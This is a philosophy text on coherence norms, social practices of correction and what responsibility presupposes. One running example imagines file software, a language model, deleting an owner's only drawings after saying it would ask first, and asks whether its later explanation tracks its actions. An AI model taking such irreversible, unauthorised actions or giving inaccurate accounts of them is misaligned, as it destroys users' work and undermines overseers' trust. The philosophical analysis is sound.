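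### Incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord agree with Kolodny that coherence as such has no authority, but they think that rationality does. They take rationality to consist in responding correctly to one's reasons. Broome rejects this and identifies rationality with coherence. In his best-known counterexample, Lois has no way of knowing that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational if she eats it.

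Kiesewetter replies that rationality concerns only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. Worsnip's (2018) review of Kiesewetter's book (both titled *The Normativity of Rationality*) illustrates this with a glass of petrol that looks like gin and tonic. Drinking it is not irrational for someone who has no sign that anything is wrong, but it is irrational for someone who has strong evidence that it is petrol and obstinately goes on believing it is gin, even if his attitudes are perfectly coherent.

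Kiesewetter argues that incoherence seems irrational because an incoherent person is guaranteed to have gone wrong somewhere. No body of evidence supports both believing that the drawings are duplicates and believing that they are not, so anyone who holds both beliefs holds at least one that her evidence does not support. An observer can know this without knowing which belief is unsupported or what the evidence is. On this view, the criticism's authority comes entirely from the reasons for and against each belief.

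But the guarantee fails when reasons permit more than one response. In one of Worsnip's examples, the evidence permits a person to give a claim any probability from 0.64 to 0.65, and so to give its negation any probability from 0.35 to 0.36. If she gives the claim 0.64 and its negation 0.35, neither assignment is a mistake by itself, but they add up to 0.99, so she is incoherent. Similarly, a diner choosing among three equally good dishes may prefer A to B, B to C, or C to A, but should not have all three preferences at once.

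Kiesewetter addresses the problem only for means and ends. He says that someone who intends an end without intending the means runs a greater risk of pointless activity, and has a reason to avoid that. But he admits that this reason can be outweighed and may sometimes be absent, and he accepts that there is no irrationality in those cases. Worsnip objects that this makes means-end incoherence a different kind of fault from the rest, and that the same difficulty arises for probabilities and preferences, where Kiesewetter offers no such remedy. Worsnip also argues that the smoker case counts against Kiesewetter, who says that the smoker ought not to intend to buy cigarettes, even while he cannot help intending to smoke. If so, the smoker's reasons require him to be incoherent, which Kiesewetter elsewhere says is impossible.

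In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue that structural rationality cannot be identified with responsiveness to reasons of any kind. More recently, Safaei has challenged the claim that rationality is only a matter of responding to reasons. On present arguments, that claim explains very well why contradictory beliefs about plain matters of fact are a fault. It explains less well why incoherent plans and preferences are a fault, because people often have several acceptable options.

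### Two defences of coherence itself

Alex Worsnip thinks that coherence is a distinct part of rationality with its own authority. In *Fitting Things Together* (2021) he says that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one of them, once she is fully aware of holding them all. Someone who sees clearly that she intends to ask first, and that she is about to delete the files without asking, will find it hard to leave things as they are. Besides describing how people behave, Worsnip claims that facts about incoherence give people reasons not to treat incoherent combinations as options when they deliberate. The employee can consider asking first or dropping that policy, but has a reason not to consider keeping the policy and ignoring it.

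*Notes to Structural Rationality* (Kiesewetter and Worsnip 2023) reports Worsnip's view that coherence is normative if there is necessarily some reason for every response that it requires. On this view, the burden of proof is lighter than it first seems. A defender of a wide-scope norm must find a reason against each incoherent combination, but need not show that coherence is valuable in the way that friendship or knowledge is. Kolodny will still ask what the reason is. If it is only that the combination is incoherent, it is hard to see what further argument would move either Kolodny or Worsnip.

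Bratman offers a more substantive reason. In his early work, which Raz discusses, he treated irrationality as a fault in the habits and processes by which people form intentions. These habits are useful because people need plans to coordinate with one another and with their own future selves. But that does not explain why anyone should stick to a useful habit on an occasion when it does no good. In later papers, collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that incoherence interferes with this each time it occurs. If a woman intends to buy a house but does nothing that she believes is necessary for buying one, she has no clear standpoint on the matter, so her own standpoint cannot guide her. Governing oneself over time also requires some stability, because a person whose plans change every few days does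 not direct her life over the long run.

This handles the case of Setiya's smoker. He cannot give up his intention whatever he thinks of it, so in this respect he is not governing himself, and making him coherent would not change that. The spiteful employee is a harder case because she could govern herself, so Bratman's argument seems to give her some reason either to carry out her plan properly or to drop it. Bratman can reply that this reason is modest and that everything else favours dropping the plan. Raz would presumably repeat that she has no reason at all to do the job properly.

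Lisa Bastian (2025) proposes that people have an imperfect duty to be coherent. An imperfect duty, like the duty to help others, leaves people some discretion about when and how far to act on it. On this view, a single lapse need not violate the duty, and the owner would have more reason to complain after the fifth unannounced deletion than after the first.

### What a charge of incoherence assumes

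The five-step argument concluded that whoever has a belief or intention ought to conform to the pattern. In the thin sense of "ought", that can be true no matter who is right about authority. But if it means that the target had a reason to do better, each of these philosophers relies on something that successful attribution does not provide.

On Kolodny's account, criticizing someone for incoherence requires that they have a point of view. When the owner tells the employee, "But you meant to ask me," he is relying on her own opinion that she had good reason to ask, so she cannot dismiss the remark without changing her mind about something. If she had never had an opinion about whether asking was worthwhile, he would have to make a different criticism and tell her what the reason was, namely that these might be the only drawings. List's conditions for agency do not guarantee a point of view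 of this kind. The mouse that heads for the cheese meets them, but it probably has no view about whether anything counts in favour of getting it. The file software generated a sentence about asking first, but asking may never have seemed to it to be worth doing. Kolodny's account leaves open whether only a conscious being can have a point of view in this sense.

Kiesewetter and Lord instead require the ability to respond to reasons. They give less weight to the target's own opinion of its reasons, so they can criticise someone whose attitudes are coherent but badly mistaken. The reasons must still be available to the target, which Lord says involves knowing how to use them as well as being in a position to know the relevant facts. Suppose that the assistant's search of the drive listed a single copy of the drawings. A human employee who read the list could have treated it as a reason to stop,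 but a script that copied the list into a log could be said to ignore a reason only figuratively. The language model falls somewhere between the two, depending on whether such a listing would reliably have changed what it did, and whether the change would have been due to what the listing indicated about the drawings.

Raz's criticism is closest to plain assessment, since he finds a fault in how an agent works without telling the agent to do anything. But he does not apply it to every malfunction. People who drop things or mix up left and right often fail to achieve their ends, but they are not irrational, because their capacity to recognise what calls for a response, and to respond to it, is not at fault. An employee who clicked on the wrong folder has made this kind of mistake. Raz also thinks that when someone's action doesn't match a supposed end, sometimes this only shows that they never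 had that end. If he does not reach for the glass on his desk, and feels no conflict or regret about it, he did not intend to drink from it. Before the owner accuses any of the three assistants of failing to act on an intention, she needs some evidence of this kind that the assistant still had the intention when the files were deleted.

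## Are the norms made by social practice?

Several philosophers think that people create the unwritten norms for beliefs and intentions by enforcing them on one another. In their view, an employee who says she intends to ask before deleting anything ought to ask because other people expect anyone who says this to do it, and will object if she doesn't.

### Learning to be predictable

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, defends a "regulative view" of how people understand one another. On the rival view, people attribute beliefs and intentions much as scientists postulate hidden causes, to explain and predict what they observe. McGeer thinks this leaves out how people react when a prediction fails. If a man professes a belief and acts against it, others call him a hypocrite, often angrily, when they could simply have concluded that he believed something else. The owner's complaint about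 the missing files is such a reaction.

McGeer uses learning chess as her model. A novice learns the rules, and other players' corrections then teach her to think in ways that suit the game. As she improves, she begins to see what her opponents are trying to do. If an opponent makes a move that makes no sense to her, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake instead of trying to work out what private rules he might be following. The two players then sort out who was mistaken.

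A child learns to have intentions in much the same way. She finds out that people expect someone who says "I'm going to feed the rabbit" to fetch the food, feed the rabbit, and speak up if she changes her mind. When she forgets, her parents remind her of what she said, and in time she reminds herself. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, says that people hold one another responsible for what they say about their own minds, and so learn to hold themselves responsible too. An adult who hasn't done what she said she would can put things right by apologising, offering an excuse, taking back what she said or changing how she acts. Nobody conforms all the time, so McGeer puts the most weight on being disposed to make such repairs when others object.

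Once people have spent years learning to do what others would expect of them, "I'm going to feed the rabbit" is a good guide to what the speaker will do. McGeer adds to Dennett's account that this learning is why the intentional stance works so well on people.

People can correct themselves by getting help from others, not only by thinking harder about their reasons. De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, describes someone who has decided to stop smoking but keeps lapsing. Each time she reconsiders, she again concludes that she should stop, but this doesn't help her do it. Her partner suggests that she ask her friends not to give her cigarettes. On McGeer's account, a smoker who takes this advice is holding herself to her intention as much as one who succeeds by reflection alone.

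McGeer accepts two facts that seem to count against the regulative view. Humans appear to be rational by nature, without training, and people can predict animals that have never learned norms of rationality. Any animal that survives must act more or less sensibly, given its needs and what it can perceive, so anyone can predict that a squirrel will run up a tree to escape a barking dog. But the squirrel complies with the norms blindly, while humans can also state them, argue about what they require and adjust their conduct to fit.

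McGeer also appeals to autism. Psychologists have written a great deal about the trouble autistic people have understanding others, but she points out that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people. This is odd if most people have a general skill for detecting mental states. It makes sense if people best understand those who follow the same norms, but also if they understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works best between similar minds. The symmetry suggests that understanding depends on likeness, but it does not show that correction produced the likeness.

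### Did humans evolve to be easy to read?

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026) gives the regulative view an evolutionary history. He starts from the fact that humans are far better than any other primate at coordinating large, long projects with strangers. Most researchers think this is because humans are unusually good at "mindreading", or working out what others think and want. Zawidzki instead credits "mindshaping", the ways people make one another's minds more alike, including imitation, teaching, enforcing norms and telling shared stories.

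In *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's 2013 book of the same name, Huebner explains why Zawidzki thinks mindreading could not have come first. Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any piece of behaviour. Someone who deletes a folder may think it holds duplicates and want the space, or think it holds originals and want revenge. Zawidzki argues that our ancestors overcame this problem by becoming easier to interpret, rather than much better at interpreting. He thinks they became easier to interpret because members of a group who had shaped one another noticed similar things and had similar ideas about what was sensible.

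Pierre Jacob disputes the premise in *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, an essay for the website Cognition and Culture. He discusses a well-known test in which a puppet called Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and another puppet moves it to a box. Children who understand false beliefs say that Sally will look in the basket. Zawidzki points out that somebody might have told Sally about the move, and thinks that a child who had mastered the concept of belief would hesitate. Jacob replies that the child's answer can be warranted without ruling out every alternative, just as people can trust their eyesight without knowing how reliable it is.

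If Jacob is right, there is less reason to think that people had to shape minds before they could read them. Correction also seems to require some mindreading, since a parent who says "you meant to feed the rabbit" must have some idea of what the child meant. But the regulative view doesn't depend on Zawidzki's evolutionary claim. People may have read minds before they shaped them, and still have used what they learned to hold one another to account.

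The best-known evidence that humans are unusually ready to conform comes from experiments on "overimitation". An adult shows a child how to get a reward out of a box. Some of her actions are necessary, such as opening the door that hides the reward, while others plainly achieve nothing, such as tapping on the box. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that children under two often leave out the useless actions, whereas older children copy them. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005), chimpanzees often copied everything when the box was opaque but left out the useless actions when it was transparent, while children kept copying them. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, compared 77 children aged three to five with 46 bonobos on a task that included visibly useless actions. The children readily copied these actions, but none of the bonobos did.

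These results suggest that young children want to do things the way other people do them. It is less clear whether they think they *ought* to, although other experiments have found that they copy more when the adult presents the task as how things should be done. But a norm about opening boxes is very different from a norm about keeping to one's intentions. Researchers also disagree about where the readiness to follow norms comes from. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the prevailing theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a larger role for cultural evolution.

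### Explaining yourself creates new expectations

Andrews (2015), in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, agrees that people understand one another largely through norms, but says they seldom need to attribute beliefs in order to predict what others will do. Shoppers in a grocery store may take a basket or a cart, or just look around, but everyone knows they should not sing an aria or knock over a display of tinned tomatoes. Beliefs and desires become important when someone does something unexpected and has to explain it.

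In Andrews's example, she arrives late for a meeting and her colleagues are irritated. If she blames the traffic, they may accept this, but they will expect her to allow for traffic next time. If she says she thought the first items did not concern her and stopped for a coffee and a croissant, they may tell her they needed her from the start. She cannot use that excuse again either. Each explanation makes sense of what she did and changes what others expect of her. Andrews calls this repeated process a spiral. Likewise, when the employee says she thought the drawings were duplicates, she explains the deletion and gives the owner a reason to expect her to check next time.

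Zawidzki thinks people need language to justify themselves in this way. His example is a scout who reports a herd to the north. The hunters find nothing there, and the scout saves her reputation by explaining that she got lost in the dark and believed she was heading north. Andrews replies that a scout without language could lead the hunters back to the place where she went wrong and mime the mistaken turn.

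She supports this with reports about animals. The psychologist Anne Russon was placing one jackfruit seed on each of three pieces of coconut shell when a young orangutan called Daidai firmly moved the second seed to join the first. Russon put it back and Daidai moved it again. The biologist Diana Reiss trained a dolphin called Circe by stepping back and waiting in silence whenever Circe made a mistake. Circe disliked the spiny tails of fish, so Reiss cut the tails off. One day Reiss forgot, and Circe spat out the fish, swam to the far side of the pool and stayed there, upright in the water, looking at her. Reiss then tested this response formally and found that Circe did the same whenever she got an uncut fish.

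Daidai and Circe were certainly objecting to something, but each was insisting on her own arrangement, which no group of orangutans or dolphins shared. Circe may only have learned that swimming away led to better fish. In *Naïve Normativity*, Andrews argues that great apes may have social norms, but partly by lowering the cognitive requirements for having one. In *How Mindshaping and Social Maintenance Can Support Shared Intentions in Great Apes*, Papadopoulos and Andrews acknowledge that there is little evidence of animals rebuking their partners in a joint activity, but argue that rebuke is only one of many ways to keep such an activity going.

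### Keeping score

McGeer and Andrews describe how people come to follow norms. Robert Brandom goes further and explains what beliefs and intentions are in terms of the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. *Making Folk Psychology Explicit* sets out his model, which he calls deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions). Each speaker keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to it, and she is entitled to it if she can give adequate reasons when others challenge her. To attribute a belief to someone is to treat her as having made this kind of commitment, and an intention is a commitment to act.

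Suppose the employee, before deleting anything, tells the owner, "Those drawings are duplicates, so I'm going to delete them." She has committed herself to a claim and to an action. On her own score she is entitled to both, because she has seen two files with the same name. The owner also puts both commitments on the employee's score, and adds a commitment to the claim that another copy exists, which she has not mentioned but which follows from what she said. But the owner remembers that the backup disk failed in March, and so does not treat her as entitled to any of these commitments.

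The owner answers, "The other copy was on the backup disk, and that failed in March." The employee records this as one of the owner's commitments. If she also accepts it, she must add it to her own score, where it conflicts with her claim that the drawings are duplicates. She can take the claim back, or defend it by pointing to a third copy in the archive. Until she does either, she is not entitled to delete the drawings, on her own score or the owner's.

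Neither of them has said anything about beliefs. In an example from *Making Folk Psychology Explicit*, a woman explains that she got up early because she had an early shift, and her questioner accepts this as a good reason without considering what she believed or wanted. Talk of belief is most useful when people disagree. The owner can say "She believes the drawings are duplicates" to treat the employee as committed to that claim without also accepting it.

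For Bilgrami, having a commitment requires a readiness to accept criticism, but in Brandom's account, scorekeepers can hold the employee to a consequence of her claim even if she has never thought of it and would at first deny it.

### Scolding a scarecrow

Suppose a village hangs a sign on a scarecrow reading "I intend to keep the crows off this field". The villagers treat this as a commitment. When crows land, they scold the scarecrow, and after the third time they take away its hat as punishment. If social practice is enough to create a norm, the scarecrow seems to have broken one.

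A community can also enforce bad norms on people who are able to follow them. McGeer admits that the norms by which people make sense of one another include some that support unjust relations between races and sexes. Huebner gives an example from Matteo Mameli, who coined the word "mindshaping" in 2001. Adults who expect girls to have certain feelings keep them away from toys and games meant for boys, and the girls may then develop in ways that seem to confirm the expectation. A girl who resists breaks a norm that her community enforces, but it does not follow that she has any reason to comply. Norms of coherence might also give people no reason to comply, and then incoherence would be no more serious than breaking an arbitrary custom.

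One reply is that social practices can create real obligations. Banknotes settle debts only because people accept them, but a debtor who hands over enough of them has really paid, and his creditor wrongs him by demanding more. Similarly, the words "I promise" bind people only because there is a practice of promising, but a woman who promises to water her neighbour's plants gains a new reason to water them.

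But duelling was also a social practice. Men who declined a challenge were often disgraced, yet few people now think they had failed in a duty. Promising has authority that duelling lacks at least partly because people reasonably rely on promises and suffer when others break them. The same can be true of stated intentions. The employee's assurance that she would ask may have led the owner to go home without backing up the drive. This gives the employee a reason to do as she said, but the reason depends on the owner's reliance, so it applies better to intentions people announce than to those they keep to themselves. If the employee had privately resolved to ask and then forgotten, the owner would have lost the same files without having relied on the employee's word. Reliance also doesn't lend authority to every norm that a community enforces, since a practice that harms the girls it shapes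 gives them no such reason to conform.

Brandom instead replies by distinguishing being committed from being taken to be committed, a distinction that scorekeepers also make when they correct one another. The owner thinks that the employee is committed to the existence of another copy, whether or not she admits it, and the employee may think that the owner has misunderstood her. No score is official, not even one that the whole community shares, so all the villagers can be wrong about the scarecrow. Critics ask what makes a score correct, if not people's acceptance of it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom answers that the practice has norms "all the way down", meaning that no description of what people merely do or are disposed to do will settle who is right. This answer blocks the inference from "everyone scolds the scarecrow" to "the scarecrow has done wrong", but it does not explain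 what mistake the villagers are making.

McGeer's account helps explain the villagers' mistake. Correction is supposed to help its target do better, and nothing they say can help a scarecrow do better. Andrews similarly argues that a child who hits someone with a branch may have broken a norm, but a tree whose branch hits someone in the wind has not, because the child is an agent who can grasp norms and change their behaviour to fit them. This deals with the scarecrow, but it requires admitting that practice is not enough by itself. It doesn't deal with unjust norms, because the people who suffer under them can also grasp and follow them.

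### Being included, and being changed by it

If the norms are social in this way, whether they apply to something depends partly on whether people make demands of it and listen to its answers, and partly on whether being treated this way affects it. McGeer requires only some minimal ability to follow the norms and a disposition to learn from correction, so the target need not already be a fully competent agent. Parents who tell a two-year-old that she said she would share are exaggerating what she understood, but by treating her as someone who keeps her word, they help her become one. McGeer thinks blame can work in a similar way.

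Whether the norms apply to someone should not depend only on whether others include them in the practice. McGeer says that people with autism who do not develop ways of thinking that fit the shared norms are "not in our game". If that meant that the norms did not apply to them, a community could put anyone beyond criticism, and perhaps beyond the right to criticise others, just by refusing to deal with them. An autistic employee who broke her word and would put it right if asked is a proper target of the owner's complaint, even if her colleagues find her hard to understand. Brandom's distinction lets us say that colleagues who leave her out of the scorekeeping are keeping score wrongly.

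A complaint must also work through the target's own sense that something was wrong. If a man shouts at a thermostat and then turns the dial, only the dial changes what the thermostat does. McGeer takes responding to a complaint to involve representing a norm and regulating oneself by it, whereas Andrews requires only a felt sense of how things should go, even if the creature could not state a rule. The human employee meets either condition if she reads her own promise, sees that she broke it and starts asking first. The records company may change its standing procedure once somebody there has read and understood the owner's complaint. Correction might shape a robot or a language model too, but if the file software improves only because an engineer reads the complaint and rewrites the code, the engineer has responded to the criticism and the software, like the thermostat, has only been adjusted.

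## Must something be a true agent before it can be held responsible?

The engineer who recorded the deletion as a defect, and refused to take the owner's complaint further, could defend himself with a short argument:

1. To criticise something for failing to act on its beliefs or intentions is to presuppose that it is bound to act on them.
2. Only true agents are bound by their beliefs and intentions.
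3. So to criticise something in this way is to presuppose that it is a true agent.

Here, "bound" means subject to a requirement that one has a reason to meet. The conclusion follows from the premises, but "criticise" and "true agent" each have several meanings, and the premises are more plausible on some meanings than on others.

### Chess programs, infants, pets and fictional characters

A chess commentator can say that a program was playing for a draw and then threw it away without supposing that the program had any reason to want a draw. So the first premise is false when the critic is only assessing the target. It is more plausible when the critic demands something of the target, such as an explanation or an apology, because it is hard to see why anyone should have to explain not doing what she had no reason to do.

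Having goals is not enough to make something a proper target for demands. Suppose a nine-month-old reaches for a spoon, then throws it on the floor as soon as her father hands it to her. He says "But you wanted it!" as a joke, though she may well have wanted the spoon and acted to get it, which is roughly what List's conditions for agency require. This is consistent with the second premise, on which true agency is necessary for being bound but need not be sufficient.

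Pets are a less clear case, because people scold them in earnest. A dog that has learned to stay off the sofa may slink away when its owner comes in, and the scolding may well keep it off in future. But a sheet of tin foil on the cushions might do the same, and nobody thinks the foil holds the dog to a rule. Some communities have even put animals on trial. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer 2018) mentions the rats of Autun, in sixteenth-century France, which were tried for the felony of stealing grain. Their lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, won the case without questioning whether rats were a fit target for a criminal complaint. Anyone who rejects the second premise because they think a practice of criticism is enough to bind its targets has to say that the law really did bind the rats.

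Readers criticise fictional characters as agents within the story, so these characters only seem to be a counterexample to the view that responsibility requires true agency. Hamlet resolves to kill Claudius but puts it off when he finds him at prayer, and many readers think the worse of him. They are judging him as he is in the play, a man with reasons and a will. Readers can also criticise from outside the story. Someone who objects that Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in the next is criticising Arthur Conan Doyle. The owner's complaint about the file software could be of either kind. She might be playing along with the helpful assistant that the model's sentences portray, or complaining about a product to the firm that made it.

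The second premise is plausible if a true agent is anything with real beliefs and goals, but then the conclusion is weak, because the baby and the dog may count as true agents. If a true agent must be able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, the conclusion is much stronger, but the premise is open to doubt. Parents ask four-year-olds to say sorry, though children that age can do little of either. Some philosophers would say the parents are only pretending to hold the child responsible, and others would say this is how children begin to become responsible.

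### Capacities first

On one view, something must have certain capacities before anyone can fittingly hold it responsible. Much of the modern discussion starts from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), which tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything people do. "Optimists" thought that blame could be justified even if determinism were true, because blame regulates behaviour usefully. "Pessimists" replied that blame is justified only if people deserve it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true.

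Strawson looked instead at how people react to one another in ordinary life. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. We resent the attitude that an action expresses, and our resentment reflects a demand that others show some goodwill.

People can try to deflect resentment with two kinds of plea. Excuses, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative", suggest that this injury did not express ill will, but leave the agent's standing as a responsible person intact. Exemptions, such as "He's only a child" and, in the language of the time, "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", are appeals to stop making the ordinary demand of this person altogether, or at least for now.

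If the employee says that a colleague had labelled the folder "spare copies", she is offering an excuse. The owner may accept it and still expect her to keep her word next time. It would be different if the owner's six-year-old son had solemnly promised to ask first and then deleted the files. Someone who says "He's only six" is making a point about the boy rather than the deletion, namely that the owner should not treat his promise like an adult's.

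When we exempt someone, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards him and think about how to manage, treat or train him. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says we can fight such a person or talk to him, but not quarrel or reason with him. We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strains of involvement, though not for long. So the engineer's objective attitude towards the file software does not show that the software lacks anything, since he could briefly take the same attitude towards the employee.

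Strawson's examples of exemption do not settle what the exempted person lacks. McGeer describes two ways of reading him, which she calls conventionalist and indicative. On the conventionalist reading, being responsible is like being fashionable. Things are fashionable because the right people approve of them, so one person can be wrong about what is in fashion, but the whole community cannot. On the indicative reading, being responsible is more like being red. People identify red things by how they look, but the property that makes them look red is in the things themselves, and in odd lighting everyone might get the colour wrong. Similarly, resentment would be how we detect a capacity that its target has whether or not anyone resents it. The trial of the rats of Autun supports the indicative reading, since we would naturally say that the whole court was wrong. A conventionalist could answer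 that we say this only because our own norms are different, but he would have to give up the thought that animal trials were a mistake.

Robert H. Wallace describes a problem that Gary Watson raised for Strawson. If only members of the moral community are responsible, extreme evil seems to exempt a person from responsibility, because it puts him outside that community. A view that puts capacities first can avoid this result, because it makes a torturer's responsibility depend on whether he was able to understand and act on the demands he rejected.

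Philip Pettit says which capacities matter. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) he proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Value relevance: the agent faces a choice in which it can do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
- Value judgment: it has the understanding and the evidence that it needs to judge the options.
- Value sensitivity: it has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

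An agent that wholly lacks the capacity for judgment or control is exempt from responsibility, while one whose capacity is only impaired may have an excuse.

The employee's choice was relevant to value because one option destroyed the only drawings of a house. It would have been relevant even if the files had been worthless, because deleting them broke her promise. She could judge the options, since she understood what a promise is and could have searched for another copy. The misleading folder label would have deprived her of evidence about the drawings, but not about the promise. She also had control, unless the deletion was, for example, a scheduled job she could not cancel. It is harder to tell whether the records company meets the conditions, because the manager who made the promise and the technician who ran the clean-up each had only part of what the conditions require.

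For the file software, the conditions are mainly useful for identifying what the owner would need to find out. The options certainly differed in value to her. The model can generate the sentence "It is wrong to delete the only copy of someone's work", but this is weak evidence that it judged anything when it issued the delete commands. An investigator could put a clear warning in some folders and see whether the software left those files alone. If it did, she would still have to find out whether it was responding to the warning's information about the drawings or only to its capital letters.

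In *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit adds an account of what the critic assumes. Someone who holds another person responsible assumes that she can make value judgments of a kind they share, and so expects her to understand that she is being charged with a failure. He also assumes that she can act as those judgments require, which makes the failure hers. If she goes along with this and makes no excuse, she assumes responsibility. So when the employee says "You're right, I should have asked," she is taking responsibility as well as reporting a failure. The software can generate the same words, but on a view that puts capacities first, apologizing cannot give it a capacity it lacked when it deleted the files.

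### When treatment helps to make the agent

Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, gives the way we treat something a larger part in making it a person. He separates a metaphysical notion of a person, as an intelligent, conscious and feeling agent, from a moral notion, as someone who is accountable and has rights and responsibilities. He then examines six familiar claims about what persons must be like:

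1. Persons are rational.
2. They are things to which we attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the stance that others take towards it.
4. A person can reciprocate that stance.
5. A person can communicate in language.
6. A person is conscious in some special way, for instance by being self-conscious.

Dennett thinks each claim is true on some interpretation. The intentional stance combines rationality, attribution and stance. Reciprocity depends on these three, language depends on reciprocity, and self-consciousness depends on language.

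The claim about stance is the most surprising. It suggests that treating something as a person is "to some extent constitutive" of its being one, rather than a response to discovering that it is one. But taking the intentional stance towards something is not enough to make it a person. Loggers in Maine told Dennett that a young spruce "wants to spread his limbs" and that pines don't like getting their feet wet. A small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" the tree into "thinking it's spring" and make it blossom. Dennett concludes that a tree is an intentional system, though a negligible one. It is obviously not a person, and nobody resents an apple tree for blossoming at the wrong time.

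Reciprocity rules the tree out, because a thing can reciprocate only if it has beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett's friend Peter Ashley had a dog that was allowed to sleep in only one chair, and one evening Ashley was sitting in it. The dog whimpered, then went and scratched at the front door. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. It looks as if she wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may simply have learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door, in which case she was treating him as a mechanism. Dennett says that a new trick, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously, would have been better evidence.

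Talking to someone requires a further layer. Dennett adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, in which a speaker who means something intends her hearer to respond partly because he recognises that she intends him to. If I leave the pieces of a broken dish where my wife will see them, so that she learns our daughter broke it, it doesn't matter whether she notices that I wanted her to learn this. It does matter if I tell her. When the employee writes "I will not delete any files without asking you", she intends the owner to rely on it partly because the owner can see that she intends this. In the 1970s, Dennett thought that instructing a computer in the programming language Fortran fell short of this, because success didn't depend on the machine recognising what anyone intended. He added that he was not claiming that no computer could ever recognise intentions.

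Dennett makes the link with responsibility only at the end, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. On his account of her view, I am responsible for an action only if I was aware of it under the description for which you hold me responsible. Otherwise I would be no better placed than anyone else to give my reasons, and there would be no special point in asking me. Reasons matter because someone who can give them can also listen to them, so others can argue her out of what she is doing. Dennett connects this with Harry Frankfurt's claim that persons, unlike other animals, can want to have different desires and want those desires to move them. To change herself in this way, a person has to ask herself for her reasons and try to persuade herself, as she would someone else.

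This gives the owner a definite reason to doubt that it is worth asking the software "Why did you do that?" If its explanation does not match anything that guided the deletion, the software can answer no better than an engineer reading the logs, and probably less well. The employee may also be wrong about her motives, but she was aware of clicking on the folder and knew what it was.

Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, objects that the intentional stance is much too thin a basis for holding something responsible. Dennett had written elsewhere that the choice to take a moral stance towards something, like the choice to attribute intentions to it, depends on one's ends and cannot be proved right or wrong. On this view, Wilson argues, a robber who only wants to keep his victim out of the way could adopt the physical stance and tie him up without raising any moral question.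 A person could also be right to exclude a neighbour from the moral community even while the neighbour took the moral stance towards that person. And if psychology ever succeeded in explaining human behaviour without mentioning beliefs, psychologists would have no moral commitments to anyone.

Wilson also objects that Dennett's conditions for personhood exclude infants and comatose patients, to whom we owe a great deal. This is a good objection to the claim that only beings who meet these conditions have rights. It isn't an objection to using them as conditions for responsibility, since nobody thinks comatose patients have to answer for anything.

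The robber is a more serious problem, but Dennett can reply that the test is whether the intentional stance would work on the victim, not whether the robber chooses to use it. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people *can* sometimes explain this way, and he later insisted that the strategy's success is an objective fact. Wilson considers this reading in a footnote and asks whether his old teddy bear, once his closest confidant, would then count as an intentional system. Like Dennett's lectern, the bear would not count, because confiding in it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

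Wilson's stronger objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. A player may do better against a strong chess program by assuming that it intends her to believe it is planning an attack on one side of the board when it is really planning one on the other. The program then has intentions about her beliefs about its intentions, which is the kind of intention Dennett thinks communication needs, yet nobody holds it responsible for deceiving her. Dennett's best answer is that she cannot ask the program for its reasons or talk it out of the attack. But that answer relies on what the program can do, whatever stance anyone takes towards it. Once Dennett adds Anscombe's condition, his view of responsibility is therefore closer to Pettit's than the claim about stance suggests. How we treat something helps to determine whether it counts as having beliefs, but the rest of what responsibility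 requires is mostly the capacity to exchange reasons.

Dennett denies that his six conditions are jointly sufficient. He says that "person" names an ideal that human beings only approximate, and that any threshold would be arbitrary. He also says that evidence that someone knowingly did wrong counts as evidence against their being a person, because a person is supposed to act rationally and justly. This is another form of Watson's problem, and it seems exaggerated. An employee who destroys drawings out of spite has acted unjustly, but she knows what she did and why, and the owner can still argue with her.

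### Blaming ahead of the capacity

In "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit allows that there can be a developmental rationale for holding an agent responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible. Parents may leave a fifteen-year-old in charge of the house and tell her that they will hold her responsible for any damage, although they doubt that she has the judgment or self-control that this implies. Treating her as if she had them gives her a reason to acquire them. Pettit applies the same rationale to groups that are not yet organised well enough to answer for what they do.

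This rationale doesn't change the three conditions, but only gives a reason why it can be worth acting as if something met them. McGeer goes further and argues that blame of this kind is fully fitting, because of what the capacity to respond to moral reasons is. She calls the attitudes involved "proleptic", a term she takes from Bernard Williams, meaning that they help bring about what they presuppose. Her view builds on the regulative view of attribution, but concerns moral responsibility as well as how people make their minds easier to read.

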